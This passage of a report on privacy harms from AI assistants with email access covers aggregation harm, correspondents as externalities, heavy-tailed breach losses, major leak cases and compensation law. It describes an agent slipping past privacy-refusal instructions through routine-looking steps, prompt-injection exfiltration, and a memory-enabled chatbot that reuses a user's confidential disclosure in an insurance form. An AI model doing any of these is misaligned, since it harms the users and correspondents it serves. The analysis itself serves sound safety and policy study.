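Chen and colleagues told the models to refuse work that invaded privacy, but this blocked almost none of the agent's steps, because each looked like routine searching or summarising. *Beyond Disclosure* describes the same difficulty in law and calls the result compositional harm. It uses the term when each step is lawful in itself, leaving out any step would have prevented the harm, and the outcome breaks the norms of the setting in which the person first shared the information, with a real effect on that person.

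Its example is a cancer survivor whose country's law lets them withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature that they fear the cancer will return. Later they ask the same chatbot to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft answers don't mention cancer, but they do mention regular hospital check-ups and a health-related career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates the survivor as a higher risk, so they pay more.

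*Beyond Disclosure* distinguishes this from cumulative risk. If two systems both have weak security, an inspector who looks at either will find a fault. In the insurance case, an inspector could approve the chatbot's memory, the drafted form and the insurer's software each in turn. The paper makes a legal argument and has no data on how often such chains occur. Its first condition is also disputable because European law lets a company use data only for the purpose for which it collected them, and the chatbot may already break that rule by reusing what it was told in confidence. Even so, nobody would notice the breach without following the information from the first conversation to the premium.

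### The inbox as a key to other accounts

Some messages are dangerous because they give access to other accounts. Most online services email a reset link to customers who forget their password, and many send login codes to the same address. Anyone who can read a person's new mail may therefore be able to take over their shopping, social media or investment accounts. Old receipts and welcome messages show which services the person has accounts with.

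This is also an aggregation harm. A list of someone's accounts contains little of interest by itself, and an expired reset link is useless. But an attacker who has the list can request a new link, and if they can also read it when it arrives, they can take over the account. A price based on how sensitive the messages are would miss this loss, because a six-digit code contains no information about a person.

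The links and codes used to get into accounts often expire within minutes or hours, so most of those in a stolen archive will no longer work. An attacker has to read them before they expire, and in an attack like EchoLeak the data go out only when the user next asks the assistant something. A leak that gives an attacker continuing access to a few new messages could therefore do the user more harm than the theft of a large archive. Accounts that require a physical key or a code sent to a phone are harder to take over through email alone.

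The archive is still useful to an attacker because years of family mail often contain the answers to security questions, such as the name of a first school or a mother's maiden name.

### Harm to correspondents

Correspondents bear some of the harm from a leak but have no say in whether the user connects the mailbox. Economists call this an externality. In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan define a data externality as the effect on one consumer of other consumers' decisions to share their data. It can be positive when people learn something useful from one another's data, but it is negative when the sharing only helps a company learn about them. A leak is a negative externality, since a correspondent learns nothing when an attacker reads the mail.

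Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant saves its user $40 worth of work a year and has a 2% chance each year of leaking the whole mailbox. A leak would do $400 of harm to the user and an average of $5 of harm to each of 500 correspondents.

| | Calculation | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | | $40 |
| Expected loss to the user | 2% × $400 | −$8 |
| Expected loss to correspondents | 2% × 500 × $5 | −$50 |
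| Total | | −$18 |

The user gains $32 a year, so connecting the mailbox is sensible for them, but everyone together loses $18. The user would bear only $400, or 14%, of the $2,900 of harm that a leak would do. Even an informed and honest answer to a survey about willingness to pay would therefore leave out 86% of the harm and 500 of the 501 people exposed. The conclusion depends on the average loss of $5 per correspondent, which is a guess. If the average were less than $3.20, the assistant would be worth having. The $5 average could also come from 499 people who lose nothing and one who loses $2,500.

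People who write to assistant users can do little to protect themselves. A woman who uses no assistant may have written to 200 people who do. If each of their mailboxes has the same 7-in-100,000 yearly chance of leaking as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one leaks is about 1.4% a year, some 200 times the risk for any single user. Each leak would expose only her side of one correspondence. But an attacker who obtained several of these mailboxes could combine details of her work from her employer's mailbox, her health from her sister's and her address from her landlord's.

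Externalities also lower the price people ask for their own data. Imagine two sisters with the same inherited disease, each of whom would want $1,000 to reveal it. If one expects the other to reveal it anyway, staying silent protects her very little, and she may accept $10. Both may then sell for $10 and give up privacy they each valued at $1,000. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Too Much Data* that this mechanism makes data too cheap and leads people to share too much. Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, find that a monopolist can collect too much data even when its users fully understand what they are agreeing to. Some people in valuation experiments may therefore ask low prices because they think their data are already out, which would make those prices a poor measure of what they would have paid to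 keep the data private.

### Data that have already leaked

The sisters' case also shows that a leak can do less harm than its contents suggest. Once one sister has revealed the disease, a leak of the other's medical file adds little harm. In the notation above, *H*(*A* ∪ *B*) is less than *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*).

Much of what ordinary thieves look for is already available to them. More than half of the British adults in the ICO's 2025 survey had experienced a data breach. If a share *q* of the people who might misuse an item already have it, a new leak does roughly (1 − *q*) × *H* of harm, where *H* is the harm the leak would do if the item were secret. If a secret phone number would be worth $50 to protect, but 80% of likely fraudsters could already look it up, the new harm is about $10. A provider could reasonably use this argument to put a very low value on leaked phone numbers and old passwords.

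The argument is weaker for other data and other recipients. A woman who fled a violent former husband is in danger if he learns her address, and he may not know it even if it is for sale on a criminal forum. Data also go out of date, so a leak of someone's current address can do harm even if five earlier ones are public. And old leaks can make new ones worse, since a stolen Social Security number is more dangerous once a mailbox supplies the answers to the security questions that go with it.

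American courts have mostly assumed that information already available to others is no longer private. Solove calls *Reporters Committee* (1989) a rare exception. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) compiles "rap sheets" on millions of people from information supplied by local, state and federal agencies. According to FindLaw, a CBS news correspondent and a press-freedom group sued after the FBI refused to release rap sheets. The Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in the compilations because records that someone might find by searching courthouses across the country differ greatly from a summary in one place. The Court applied similar reasoning in *Carpenter* (2018) to long records of a person's movements in public.

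Cheap profiling weakens that reasoning for facts on the open web. If anyone can assemble a profile for $3, leaking a finished one saves an attacker only $3 and a few minutes. The leak may still do harm, because some people who would read a profile would never have bothered to make one. The reasoning still holds fully for private letters, because a search engine can't find them.

### Pricing leaks one at a time

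Leaked messages do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms when each supplies information the others lack, and less when they repeat the same information. Both cases are common in an inbox.

| What leaks | Harm compared with the sum of the parts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed patient's diagnosis, and the patient's name | More | Neither exposes anyone alone |
| A list of accounts, and the power to read reset links | More | Together they open the accounts |
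| The same home address in two messages | Less | The second adds nothing |
| Two letters that each prove the same affair | Less | A blackmailer needs only one |

An assessor who prices leaks one at a time therefore has to decide what the recipient already knows. If that knowledge is *K*, the harm done by a new leak *A* is:

*H*(*K* ∪ *A*) − *H*(*K*)

Suppose the diagnosis and the name together would do $20,000 of harm, and two different assistants leak one each to the same attacker. If the assessor assumes the attacker knows nothing, each leak is valued at $0 and the total is $20,000 too low. If the assessor assumes the attacker already has the other half, each leak is valued at $20,000 and the total is $20,000 too high. With two letters about the same affair, the errors reverse, because the assessor counts the harm twice under the first assumption and leaves it out under the second.

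One solution, which economists call the Shapley value, is to average each leak's cost over the two orders in which the leaks could have happened. This gives $10,000 each and the correct total. But it requires knowing about both leaks, and a company that has leaked half of a secret seldom knows who holds the other half. A more practical rule is to treat everything an attacker could take during one period of access as a single loss, such as a whole mailbox that a prompt injection reaches, and to price that loss assuming the attacker can also search the public web.

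Accidental leaks need a different assumption, because the recipient often already knows the person. If a manager has noticed an employee's three Tuesday absences, wig and sudden interest in the company's sick-pay rules, the word "hospital" in a leaked calendar entry would be enough for the manager to guess that the employee is being treated for cancer.

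## Who suffers the largest losses, and how large can they be?

A few incidents expose far more people than all the others, and a few of the people exposed suffer far more harm than the rest. An incident can expose many people without severely harming any of them, or expose few people and cause severe harm. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, name a 2013 theft from Yahoo as the largest breach on record, with nearly three billion accounts. Most of the account owners probably noticed nothing. A leak that reveals where one woman is hiding exposes only her, but she may be killed as a result.

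Both patterns are heavy tails, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Wealth also has a heavy tail, so one billionaire in a crowd of 1,000 could own more than the other 999 people together. Researchers have measured the tail across incidents many times. The tail across people matters more for a leaked inbox, but the evidence on it is indirect.

### The tail across incidents

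Many heavy tails roughly follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. If *L* is the size at which the tail starts and α is the tail exponent, then:

chance that a loss exceeds *x* = (*L* ÷ *x*)^α

The exponent measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare if the exponent is 2, but only five times as rare if it is 0.7.

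The exponent also determines whether the theoretical average loss is finite. We can sort losses into bands, each ten times as large as the one below, such as $1,000 to $10,000 and $10,000 to $100,000. At an exponent of 1.5, each band adds about a third as much to the average as the band below it, so the total approaches a finite limit. At an exponent of 1, every band adds the same amount, and at 0.7, each band adds about twice as much as the one below. In both cases the total grows without limit, so the theoretical average is infinite at any exponent of 1 or less.

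Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of people whose identities an organisation lost in one incident. The exponent was the same for different types and sizes of organisation. By their formula, an exponent of 0.7 means that doubling the period multiplies the total number of identities lost by about 2.7, because a longer record is more likely to include a giant breach. The largest possible loss is about twenty times as great for an organisation ten times as large. This is worrying for AI assistants if a few large providers serve most users.

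The tail may since have become heavier. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, modelled the sizes of breaches from 2000 to 2015 using a power law with a maximum size. The exponent fell steadily from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. On the 2015 figures, a breach of more than 50,000 records has a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million, compared with about 4% using the 2007 exponent and the same maximum.

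Wheatley and colleagues put the maximum size of a data breach at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. But the Yahoo theft, fifteen times as large, had already happened, though its full extent became public only in 2017. An upper limit estimated from known breaches can therefore be too low by a factor of ten or more when it is published.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different conclusion when they analyzed 2,253 American breaches that became public between 2005 and September 2015. They tried more than 20 types of distribution and could reject all but the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution can have a heavy tail, but its average is always finite. It tends to arise when things grow by random percentages, as companies do, so breach sizes may reflect the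 sizes of customer lists. They also found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade, and thought a few giant breaches had created the appearance of a trend.

The lognormal curve that Edwards and colleagues fitted to data breaches fits worst for the very largest ones, which matter most. Their model gave a 25.7% chance of another breach of 80 million records within three years. About two years later, Yahoo revealed that its breach was nearly forty times that size. One event can't refute such a forecast, but it suggests caution about using the lognormal for extreme breaches. Part of the disagreement with power-law studies probably comes from method, because those studies usually fit only the largest events, while Edwards and colleagues fitted one curve to breaches of all sizes. The two curves can look much alike where data are plentiful.

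Eling and colleagues estimated separate exponents for attacks and accidents in three databases, and most were below one. For financial losses, their preferred estimates run from 0.64 to 1.15, but each relies on only 34 to 87 large losses, and three of the four 95% confidence intervals include 1, so we can't tell from these data whether the average loss is infinite in theory. The estimates also depend on where the tail is taken to begin. For the number of people affected by accidental breaches in one database, two standard methods of choosing that point gave exponents of 0.38 and 0.74.

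Both accidents and attacks had heavy tails. Eling and colleagues found more extreme events from negligence than from outside attackers, perhaps because an attacker targets particular data, while an internal error can affect everything in a system. Providers should therefore not assume that an assistant's mistakes will always be small.

The newest estimate concerns the number of organisations that a single event hits. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find more than 150 multi-victim events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. The exponent was 0.74, though a lognormal fitted about as well. They extrapolate that an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data would occur about once in 206 years. That estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years across random resamples of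 the data.

| What the study counted | Tail exponent | How much rarer an event ten times as large is |
|---|---|---|
| Identities lost (Maillart and Sornette) | 0.7 | 5 times |
| Records lost, 2007 (Wheatley and colleagues) | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Records lost, 2015 (Wheatley and colleagues) | 0.37 | 2.3 times |
| People or records affected (Eling and colleagues) | 0.43 to 0.82 | 2.7 to 6.6 times |
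| Money lost by organisations (Eling and colleagues) | 0.64 to 1.15 | 4.4 to 14 times |
| Organisations hit by one event (Henderson and colleagues) | 0.74 | 5.5 times |

*The last column follows from the exponents.*

A flaw in a popular assistant would expose many customers at once, so it most resembles the events that Henderson and colleagues studied. They point out that reactions can limit such events. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies it had not yet reached shut down their computers. An assistant's provider can react even faster by switching off a feature for everybody, as Superhuman did, but only if it knows about the attack.

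Tail exponents for the number of records exposed are a poor guide to financial losses. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no distinct pattern linking the number of records exposed to the size of the loss. Financial losses are also heavy-tailed. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) reports a mean loss of $19.05 million for 963 malicious breaches, 38 times the median of $0.50 million. Shevchenko and colleagues found that the mean was more than 100 times the median in some categories. However, they had recorded losses for only 3.5% of incidents, and losses from the rest may differ.

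Other work supports the lower estimates. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, well below the range of 1 to 2 that Swiss insurance regulators use by default for most major damage losses.

### What an infinite average means when losses have a limit

Losses from a data breach have an upper limit, because a breach can't expose more people than exist and a company can't lose more than it owns. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that anything with an upper limit has a finite average. But the limit may be so far above every loss yet observed that the data look the same as they would without one. In that case, it is a mistake to report an infinite average because the estimated tail exponent is below one, and it is also a mistake to treat the average of past losses as the true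 average.

Taleb and Cirillo's solution is to stretch the scale. If a loss *Y* lies between a minimum *L* and a limit *H*, they replace it with:

*Z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*) ÷ (*H* − *L*))

This hardly changes losses far below the limit but moves the limit to infinity. With a minimum of 1,000 people and a limit of 100 million, a breach of 1 million stays at about 1 million, while one of 99 million becomes about 460 million. The analyst fits a power law to the stretched losses and converts the result back to the original scale. Taleb and Cirillo call the resulting average the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data.

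A cruder calculation shows how much depends on the limit. Suppose the smallest breach exposes 1,000 people, the exponent is 0.7, and any breach that would exceed the limit counts as equal to the limit.

| Largest possible breach | Median breach | Average breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people | 2,700 | 24,000 |
| 100 million people | 2,700 | 103,000 |
| 8 billion people | 2,700 | 390,000 |

The typical breach is the same size in each row, but the average varies sixteenfold. A company would be slow to learn from its own breaches which row is right, because only about one in 100 would affect more than 720,000 people. Even after decades of careful record-keeping, its estimate of its average loss could be several times too low.

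Analysts often avoid the problem by cutting off the tail at a chosen level. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes this as one of several methods, and notes that nobody can be sure any real data come from a distribution with an infinite average. Cutting off the tail is reasonable when the limit has a basis outside the data. For a single assistant, the number of its users plus the number of their correspondents provides such a limit. Cutting it off just above the worst loss so far instead excludes the losses that are most important to include in the estimate.

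### The tail across people

The other tail describes how unequally harm falls on the people whose data leak. Suppose the harm per person follows a power law with an exponent α above one. The share of all harm borne by the worst-hit fraction *q* of people is then:

share = *q*^(1 − 1/α)

The formula follows from the smallest harm that places a person in the worst-hit fraction *q*, which is *L* × *q*^(−1/α). The average harm in that group is α ÷ (α − 1) times this threshold. Multiplying the group's average by *q* gives its contribution to the overall average, and dividing that contribution by the overall average, *L* × α ÷ (α − 1), gives the formula.

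| Tail exponent | Share borne by the worst-hit 10% | By the worst-hit 1% | By the worst-hit 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

The formula does not work when the exponent is one or less, because the total is then infinite. If individual harm had a limit, the share could be calculated, but it would depend on the limit.

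A survey of 100 victims would have a 37% chance of including nobody from the worst-hit 1%. Those people would bear two-thirds of the harm if the Pareto exponent is 1.1, and a fifth if it is 1.5.

No known study has measured how harm varies from person to person after inboxes leak. The exponents for incidents don't show this, because they describe the number of people affected or a company's losses, not the harm to each person. The nearest substitute is the American identity-theft survey, in which victims' mean financial loss was nearly six times the median. If losses followed a power law with that ratio, the exponent would be about 1.1 and the worst-hit 1% of victims would bear about 66% of the losses. Under a lognormal distribution with the same ratio, they would bear about 33%. Both shares are large, but the twofold difference comes entirely from the choice of distribution.

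Even an accurate distribution of losses from identity theft might not fit leaks from inboxes. The survey covers stolen money but not blackmail over an affair or a beating by a relative, so it probably makes the harm look more evenly spread than it is. Some of the worst outcomes have come from quite different leaks.

### Four leaks and their worst consequences

Vastaamo was a Finnish psychotherapy provider whose patient records included therapists' notes. According to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*, a hacker broke into its systems in 2018 and tried to extort money in 2020, first from the company and then from its patients. The database covered about 33,000 patients, and more than 24,000 people reported receiving ransom demands. When many refused to pay, therapy notes appeared online. The victims included children and people in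 treatment for severe trauma. The hacker's conviction is now final, and the appeal court found that the crimes caused exceptional harm.

Some of the harm reached people who had never been patients. *Cybersecurity*, an article on digital mental health, notes that therapy records may name a patient's abuser or list a relative as an emergency contact. A leaked inbox also exposes its owner's correspondents.

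Bitdefender, citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reports that a lawyer for about 1,500 victims told the court that families had contacted her firm about relatives who took their own lives after the notes appeared. The report doesn't establish how many of these deaths the leak caused. At Finland's general suicide rate of roughly 13 per 100,000 people a year, about four in a group of 33,000 would die by suicide each year without any leak, and more in a group of people in therapy. But a person in treatment for trauma whose notes suddenly become public is in obvious danger, and it would be surprising if the leak had contributed to none of these deaths.

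Compensation amounts do not show how unequal the harm was. According to the Finnish State Treasury's *Victims of the Vastaamo data breach*, state compensation for distress can't exceed €3,600, and guidelines for extortion put the maximum at €500 to €2,000. The scheme covers distress over the extortion but not over the leak itself. teiss' *Thousands of Vastaamo leak victims seek higher compensation amid ongoing legal battle* reports that one victim was awarded €7,000 in 2023, when the Helsinki Court of Appeal decided that the standard guidelines could not account for the psychological harm. Measured by these sums, the worst case would seem about 14 times as bad as a mild one (€7,000 against €500), when it may have been thousands of times as bad.

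In 2015 hackers published details of about 36 million accounts from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The details included email addresses, payment records and sexual preferences. Many of the accounts were fake or abandoned, and their exposure presumably did little harm. Other members received blackmail demands, and some faced divorce. The widow of a pastor in New Orleans said that his suicide note mentioned the leak. The site had not verified email addresses, so people could also come under suspicion because a stranger had signed up with their address.

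The average harm per account in the Ashley Madison leak was probably small, but that average would overstate the harm to the owner of a forgotten account and greatly understate the harm to the pastor. Every real member had the same secret, so the differences in harm came from members' circumstances, such as a spouse who did not know or a job that depended on a reputation for fidelity.

Even a name and a place of work can put someone in danger. In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom-of-information request with a spreadsheet that had a hidden sheet listing the surname, initials, rank and place of work of all 9,483 officers and staff. The police later said that dissident republicans, who target officers, had obtained the list. Some officers hide their work even from neighbours and relatives. Officers told the ICO that they had lost sleep and paid for cameras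 at home. No killing has been publicly linked to the list, so most of the harm so far has been fear and precautions. An officer with a rare surname in a small town may have to move, while the danger to one with a common surname is slight.

In February 2022 someone at the British Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's secure systems. It contained details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces and feared the Taliban. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. It began relocating some of those at greatest risk, and a court order kept the leak and the relocations secret until July 2025.

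Accounts conflict on how much danger the leak added. Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, reviewed the case for the government in 2025. He concluded that appearing on the list was unlikely, by itself, to make someone a target, because the Taliban already had plenty of other information about people who had worked for the former government or its allies. Later that year, the charity Refugee Legal Support and academic researchers submitted survey results to a parliamentary committee. Of 231 respondents whom the ministry had told about the leak, 49 said a relative or colleague had been killed as a result.

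Neither source establishes how many people died because of the leak. People who had lost someone may have been more likely to answer the survey, several could have reported the same death, and few could know how the killers had found their victim. Rimmer had limited means of finding out what happened in Afghan villages, and the government that commissioned his review had an interest in reassuring news. Both sources could also be partly right, because the list revealed little about a former officer whose service was common knowledge but might have been the only evidence against an interpreter who had kept his work secret. An average across the whole list would understate the harm to people like the interpreter.

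### One death among thousands of leaks

Very rare deaths can dominate the average severity of a leak. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The earlier estimate for ordinary criminal misuse was about $465 per mailbox. The first figure is about 28,000 times the second, so one death in every 28,000 leaks would do as much harm, on this scale, as the ordinary misuse of all 28,000 mailboxes.

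The Vastaamo database covered 33,000 people, so a single death caused by that leak would be close to this rate. Victim surveys would rarely detect deaths at such a rate. The ICO's survey of 8,019 adults would probably not have included anyone whose data had led to a death, and people who had died could not respond. The absence of deaths from a dataset of that size is therefore weak evidence that the average is near $465.

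The comparison has limits. Regulators' $13 million figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to die, and it leaves out the family's grief. Leaks of therapy notes and lists of police officers are more dangerous than a leak of the average mailbox. Their death rates, even if known, would therefore overstate the risk for mailboxes in general, although some mailboxes contain therapy correspondence or belong to police officers.

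### Who is at risk?

An at-risk user is someone who could face violence, prosecution, blackmail or ruin if their data were exposed. The four leaks exposed patients with a stigmatised illness, people with a secret that could end a marriage, police officers, and refugees from a hostile government. Other at-risk users include a journalist's confidential source, a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality, and a woman hiding from a violent partner.

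No list of at-risk groups can be complete. *SoK: A Framework for Unifying At-Risk User Research* (Warford, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) identifies ten risk factors found across such groups. Some come from society, such as marginalisation or hostile laws. Others come from relationships, as when the attacker is a partner or the person relies on someone else to manage their devices. The rest are personal circumstances, such as fame or access to something an attacker wants. These factors can make an attack more likely, worsen its consequences, or both.

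When the same factor raises both the probability and the severity of a leak, multiplying the two averages underestimates the expected loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of users have a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a leak that would do $500 of harm, and 1% have a 1-in-100 chance of one that would do $500,000. The expected yearly loss is 5 cents per person in the first group and $5,000 in the second, or about $50 on average across all users. Multiplying users' average probability of a leak (about 1 in 5,000) by the average harm a leak would do to them (about $5,500) gives about $1.10, which is too low by a factor of about 45.

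The error can be smaller for an attack that hits users at random, but an attacker with access to many mailboxes can choose whom to target. They could use a language model to search every mailbox for messages from a women's refuge or an HIV clinic, at a few dollars per mailbox, and then concentrate on the people most likely to pay.

A person's risk can also change suddenly. A user who grants an assistant permissions while happily married may be hiding from their spouse two years later, with those permissions still in place. A change of government can turn an old membership list into evidence for a prosecution. A risk label that the provider assigned at sign-up would not reflect either change.

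### Can a provider identify at-risk users without a further intrusion?

The provider could have a model scan each mailbox for signs that the user is at risk, such as a court's protection order or letters from an oncologist. In contextual-integrity terms, this would move information from a court or a clinic into a company's risk file, which the sender never intended. The list of at-risk users would also be more dangerous than almost any single mailbox, because a thief or a hostile government would no longer need to search for those users.

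The scan would also make many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of ten million users are at risk, and that the scan flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 90,000 at-risk users and 495,000 others, and miss 10,000 who are at risk. About 85% of the people flagged would not be at risk. These accuracy figures are invented and fairly generous, because someone who is careful about a secret may leave few signs of it in their mail.

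Asking users directly is less intrusive, but people in danger have good reasons not to tell a technology company, and some don't know they are in danger. Anyone can turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode, which restricts an iPhone's features to make targeted attacks harder, without giving a reason. An assistant could offer a similar setting that keeps it out of chosen folders or stops it from sending anything outside without approval. If enough ordinary users turned the setting on, having it on would reveal little about any one of them. It would still protect only people who knew about it and accepted the inconvenience.

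A provider can estimate severity without knowing which users are at risk, as long as it knows roughly what share of users are and how much worse a leak would be for them. Anonymous surveys and public statistics on partner violence, for example, could give a rough figure for the share without anyone reading users' email. The surveys would have to be large, because a sample the size of the ICO's would include only about eight people from a group that makes up one in 1,000 of the population.

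None of these methods identifies at-risk people who have written to the user. If a woman in hiding has emailed her new address to her sister, for example, only the sister can choose the stricter setting, and she may not do so because she sees no danger to herself.

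## Who pays when an assistant leaks data, and how much?

Most people whose data is leaked receive no compensation. Those who do usually get between a few dollars and a few hundred, and very few get thousands. There seem to be no published awards for leaks by AI assistants, so the best guide to what a provider would pay is cases about hacked databases, misdirected letters and credit reports. These awards are poor measures of harm, but they matter because a provider that expects to pay little for a leak has less reason to prevent one.

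### What a claimant must prove in American courts

A person who sues for damages in an American federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that the court can remedy. The leading case on standing for privacy claims is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting agency, sold businesses an alert that compared a customer's name with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The alert compared only first and last names, so thousands of law-abiding people matched. In 2011, a car salesman refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, because Ramirez's name was on a "terrorist list".

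Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, which need no proof of the amount lost, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, which an appeals court reduced to $3,936.88. The Supreme Court then ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could claim over the alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to outside businesses during the relevant months. The Court compared those other 6,332 files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. At the reduced rates, the 1,853 people would receive about $9 million in total, compared with about $40 million for all 8,185.

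The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their files at any moment. The Court replied that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it but can't, by itself, justify damages. It gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. The Court left open whether someone who knows about a risk could claim damages for the resulting distress. The 6,332 could not make that claim because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

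Under this ruling, a person whose medical file an assistant read unnecessarily would probably have no federal claim for damages if nobody outside saw it. The claim would be stronger if an attacker received the file. In 2022 a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after a ransomware gang published her records on the dark web. A leak to one colleague is harder to match to a traditional harm, because the traditional wrong of publicising private facts usually requires a wide audience. The Supreme Court requires only a close relationship to a traditional harm, so such a claim could still succeed. State courts also have their own rules on standing and can hear some claims that federal courts must refuse.

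### Fixed damages and settlements

California's privacy law lets people claim fixed damages after certain breaches. Since January 2025 the range has been $107 to $799 per person per incident, or the actual loss if that is higher. The claimant has to show that someone stole or disclosed unencrypted data because the business lacked reasonable security. The law covers only listed kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical information, or an email address with its password, so it would usually not cover a leaked letter about an affair.

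A breach affecting a million Californians could therefore cost between $107 million and $799 million in fixed damages alone. Companies usually settle such cases before a verdict, and the settlement fund is very small relative to the number of people affected.

| Breach | Settlement fund | People affected | Fund per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | $117.5 million | 194 million | $0.61 |
| Capital One | $190 million | 98 million | $1.94 |
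| Equifax | up to $425 million | 147 million | $2.89 |
| T-Mobile (2021) | $350 million | 76.6 million | $4.57 |

Most people never claim, so those who do can receive much more than the last column suggests. T-Mobile's settlement offered $25 to people who claimed without proof of loss, but $100 to Californians, because California's fixed damages gave them a stronger position. Larger fixed damages have a larger effect. Illinois sets damages of at least $1,000 for collecting biometric data without consent. Facebook settled a case about face recognition there for $650 million, even though nobody had stolen the data, and about 1.6 million claimants received nearly $400 each.

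The owner of Ashley Madison, the dating site for affairs, settled for $11.2 million. Members who could document their losses could claim up to $3,500. That would be little for someone who had lost a marriage or a career, and claimants had to identify themselves as members. The judge had already refused to let the lead plaintiffs use pseudonyms. People who sue over a leaked secret risk being identified, so those with the most to hide have the strongest reasons not to sue.

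### Compensation in the European Union

Article 82 of the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023) summarises the leading case. Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, had used an algorithm to estimate people's political leanings. One man sought €1,000 for the upset of being linked to a party, although the company had not shared the estimate with anyone.

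The Court ruled that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them, but that the damage does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. A European can therefore claim for distress over data that never left the company, which is much harder for an American after *TransUnion*. The GDPR has no rules for calculating the amount, so national courts set it.

In the next major case, hackers took data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, and it appeared online in 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Cybercrime* (2023) explains that fear of someone misusing the data can itself count as damage. The success of the attack did not prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. It could not escape liability merely because criminals had carried out the attack. The provider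 of an assistant that leaked data through a prompt injection would be in the same position. It would have to produce its test results and its record of fixing flaws, which a victim could not otherwise see.

Awards have varied widely. In November 2024 the German Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data was damage in itself, and suggested about €100 for the claimant. In that case, unknown people had collected data on about 533 million Facebook users by entering telephone numbers into the site's contact search. If all of the roughly six million affected users in Germany claimed €100, the total would be about €600 million. The court also listed factors that should affect the amount, including how sensitive the data are, how many people received them, and whether the victim can regain control. Based on these factors, awards for leaked mailboxes ought to be higher.

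In January 2025 the EU's General Court awarded Thomas Bindl, a German resident, €400 because a European Commission website had sent his internet address to Meta in the United States. The National Law Review reports that the damage was his uncertainty about how the address was being processed. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that the case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Bindl appealed against part of the judgment (*EUR-Lex's Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl*, 2025). In October 2025 the same court awarded a scientist €50,000 because the EU's anti-fraud office had included personal information in a press release (Latham & Watkins' *GCEU Awards €50,000 in Non‑Material Damages for Unlawful OLAF Data Disclosure*). The larger award shows that European judges can recognise a severe harm when one identifiable person proves it.

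The case most like an assistant's ordinary mistakes involved a job application. An employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, sent an applicant's personal data to someone outside the recruitment process, who then contacted the applicant. According to A&O Shearman, the Court of Justice accepted in September 2025 that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant demonstrates it. The Court had already ruled in 2024 that a company can't escape liability just because an employee ignored its instructions. The same would presumably apply to a company whose assistant ignored an instruction to be discreet.

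### Are fear and loss of control damage?

Solove and another legal scholar, Danielle Citron, argued in 2018 that courts should treat both the increased risk after a breach and the resulting anxiety as real harms. Anyone choosing between two otherwise identical mailboxes would prefer the one whose password had not been stolen, even if the thief had not yet used the stolen password. In 2022 they added that a company can cause great harm by harming millions of people slightly, and that courts should not require proof of individual harm when a lawsuit is meant to deter.

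TransUnion replied that time will show whether a risk turns into harm, and the victim can sue then. The Supreme Court of the United States found this persuasive. The argument works less well for a leaked mailbox than for a car that either crashes or doesn't, because a blackmailer may wait years before using a letter. By then, the evidence may be gone and the deadline for suing may have passed.

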